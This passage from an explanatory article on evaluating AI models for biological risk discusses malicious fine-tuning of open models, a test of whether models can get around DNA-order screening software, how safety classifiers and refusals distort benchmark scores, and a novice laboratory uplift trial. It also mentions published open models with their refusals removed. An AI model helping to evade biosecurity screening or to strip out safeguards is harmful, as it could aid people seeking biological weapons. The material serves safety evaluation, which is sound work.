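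Wallace and colleagues also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what other open models already offered. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models, so the comparison probably overstated its relative danger, which strengthens their conclusion. But they warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

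Repeated attempts can reveal more capability even without training. In another SecureBio test, a model must divide a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that someone could later reassemble. Beam succeeded in 82.1% of its completed attempts, but it solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. On a harder task, which tests whether a model can get around the software that screens DNA orders, it scored 27.9% on average, and its best score out of three averaged 51.6%. The higher figure assumes that an attacker could pick out the best attempt. These results are rough because each task has just ten problems.

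### When safeguards distort the score

Outside testers usually have to use a model's public version. The main example in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Separate programs called classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. A user who sent a flagged prompt got a refusal or an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

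Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures instead, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

Neither figure measures what Fable 5 can do. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one treats blocked questions as if the model had got them wrong. Let $a$ be the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and $r$ the share that the safeguards blocked. Without the safeguards, its score would lie somewhere in the range

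$$a \le S \le a + r$$

assuming that it would do equally well on the questions it had already answered. The difference between the two published scores comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so $r$ must be at least 37.6%. Fable 5's own score could therefore have been anywhere from 55.56% to 93.18% or higher. Opus 4.8's success suggests that it was near the top of this range, because Fable 5 was generally the stronger model.

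Leaving out blocked questions can still skew the score, because those questions may be harder or easier than the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks on which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so we cannot tell from these rates alone how much ability the safeguards hid.

Evaluations are most distorted where a missed capability would matter most. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score dropped by only 0.22 points, but the safeguards blocked nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's Claude Code software, a switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so a careless tester could have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. Testers who relied on public access also could not use Mythos 5, although METR had access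 to it before release.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the safety classifiers describes a model that the public can't reach, and that the developer can adjust the classifiers at any time. This is a good reason to test with safeguards on as well as off and report both scores, but safeguards sometimes fail or don't run. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. This doesn't mean that any of them misused the models, but many people outside the company could use them without these filters.

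Refusals affect some models' scores much less. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, and its score rose only from 37.9% to 39.8% when Reflection AI excluded the refused questions. A published refusal rate lets readers see whether refusals could have lowered a score by much.

### What novices gained in a real laboratory

High test scores can also overstate the danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks based on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. The participants worked alone in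 a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. The models included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on matched VCT questions, but access to them did not give beginners a significant advantage in the lab.

Other results slightly favoured the group with AI models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without the models, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. When the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran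 from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small disadvantage and a substantial benefit.

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial may also have understated what the models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. Because the work involves judging the health of cells by eye, those participants may have missed some of the most useful help. Participants also struggled to get correct DNA sequences and materials from the models for one of the core tasks. Specialised software or a more skilled user might have done better.

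But neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more use and better results. The evidence is inconclusive because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. A trial that randomly assigned some participants to longer training with images would test the link directly.

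Whether the trial was under-elicited depends on whose ability it was meant to measure. It gives a realistic estimate of what beginners with four hours of training could achieve with mid-2025 models. It probably understates what a practised user could have achieved with them, and it cannot show what newer models would add. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case.

Participants with and without access to AI models rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show cell-handling techniques that are hard to describe in words. Models that can watch someone work or produce a demonstration might teach these techniques better than text-heavy chats do, so results from those chats may not apply to such models.

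A test can understate what a model knows and also overstate how much that knowledge helps a beginner, so the trial doesn't undermine the evidence that tests miss capabilities. An assessor needs evidence about both what the model knows and how much it helps beginners, because an expert may be able to use answers that a beginner can't.

### What rules and company frameworks ask for

Developers who sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to test their models for systemic risks in the relevant modalities, which would include images, audio or video where those matter to the risk. They also agree to draw out a model's capabilities as well as people who might realistically misuse it could, and to set safety margins in case their tests understate what the model can do. A developer that tested an image-capable model's virology skills only in text would have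 to explain why images did not matter.

OpenAI's framework defines the danger by what people could do with a model. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", enabling them to create known biological threats. A VCT score measures this only indirectly, since the test does not involve novices or laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial comes much closer, though it used harmless substitutes and left out steps such as obtaining materials. For open models, OpenAI also says that tests should ideally reflect the range of ways other people could modify the models.

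Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before its August 2026 report. A new threshold changes the safety margin even if the model's score stays the same, so readers comparing two reports need to check which threshold each one used.

When Meta assessed its code model, it made the narrower assumption that attackers would not be experts in developing language models. It therefore did not try malicious fine-tuning, though it plans to add such tests. It did try several system prompts, which are general instructions given before a question, and reported the best score in each area. This can slightly overstate a model's ability, but in a safety test that is better than understating it.

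For an open model, that assumption is weak. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. Only one person needs the skill to retrain a model, because everyone else can download the result.
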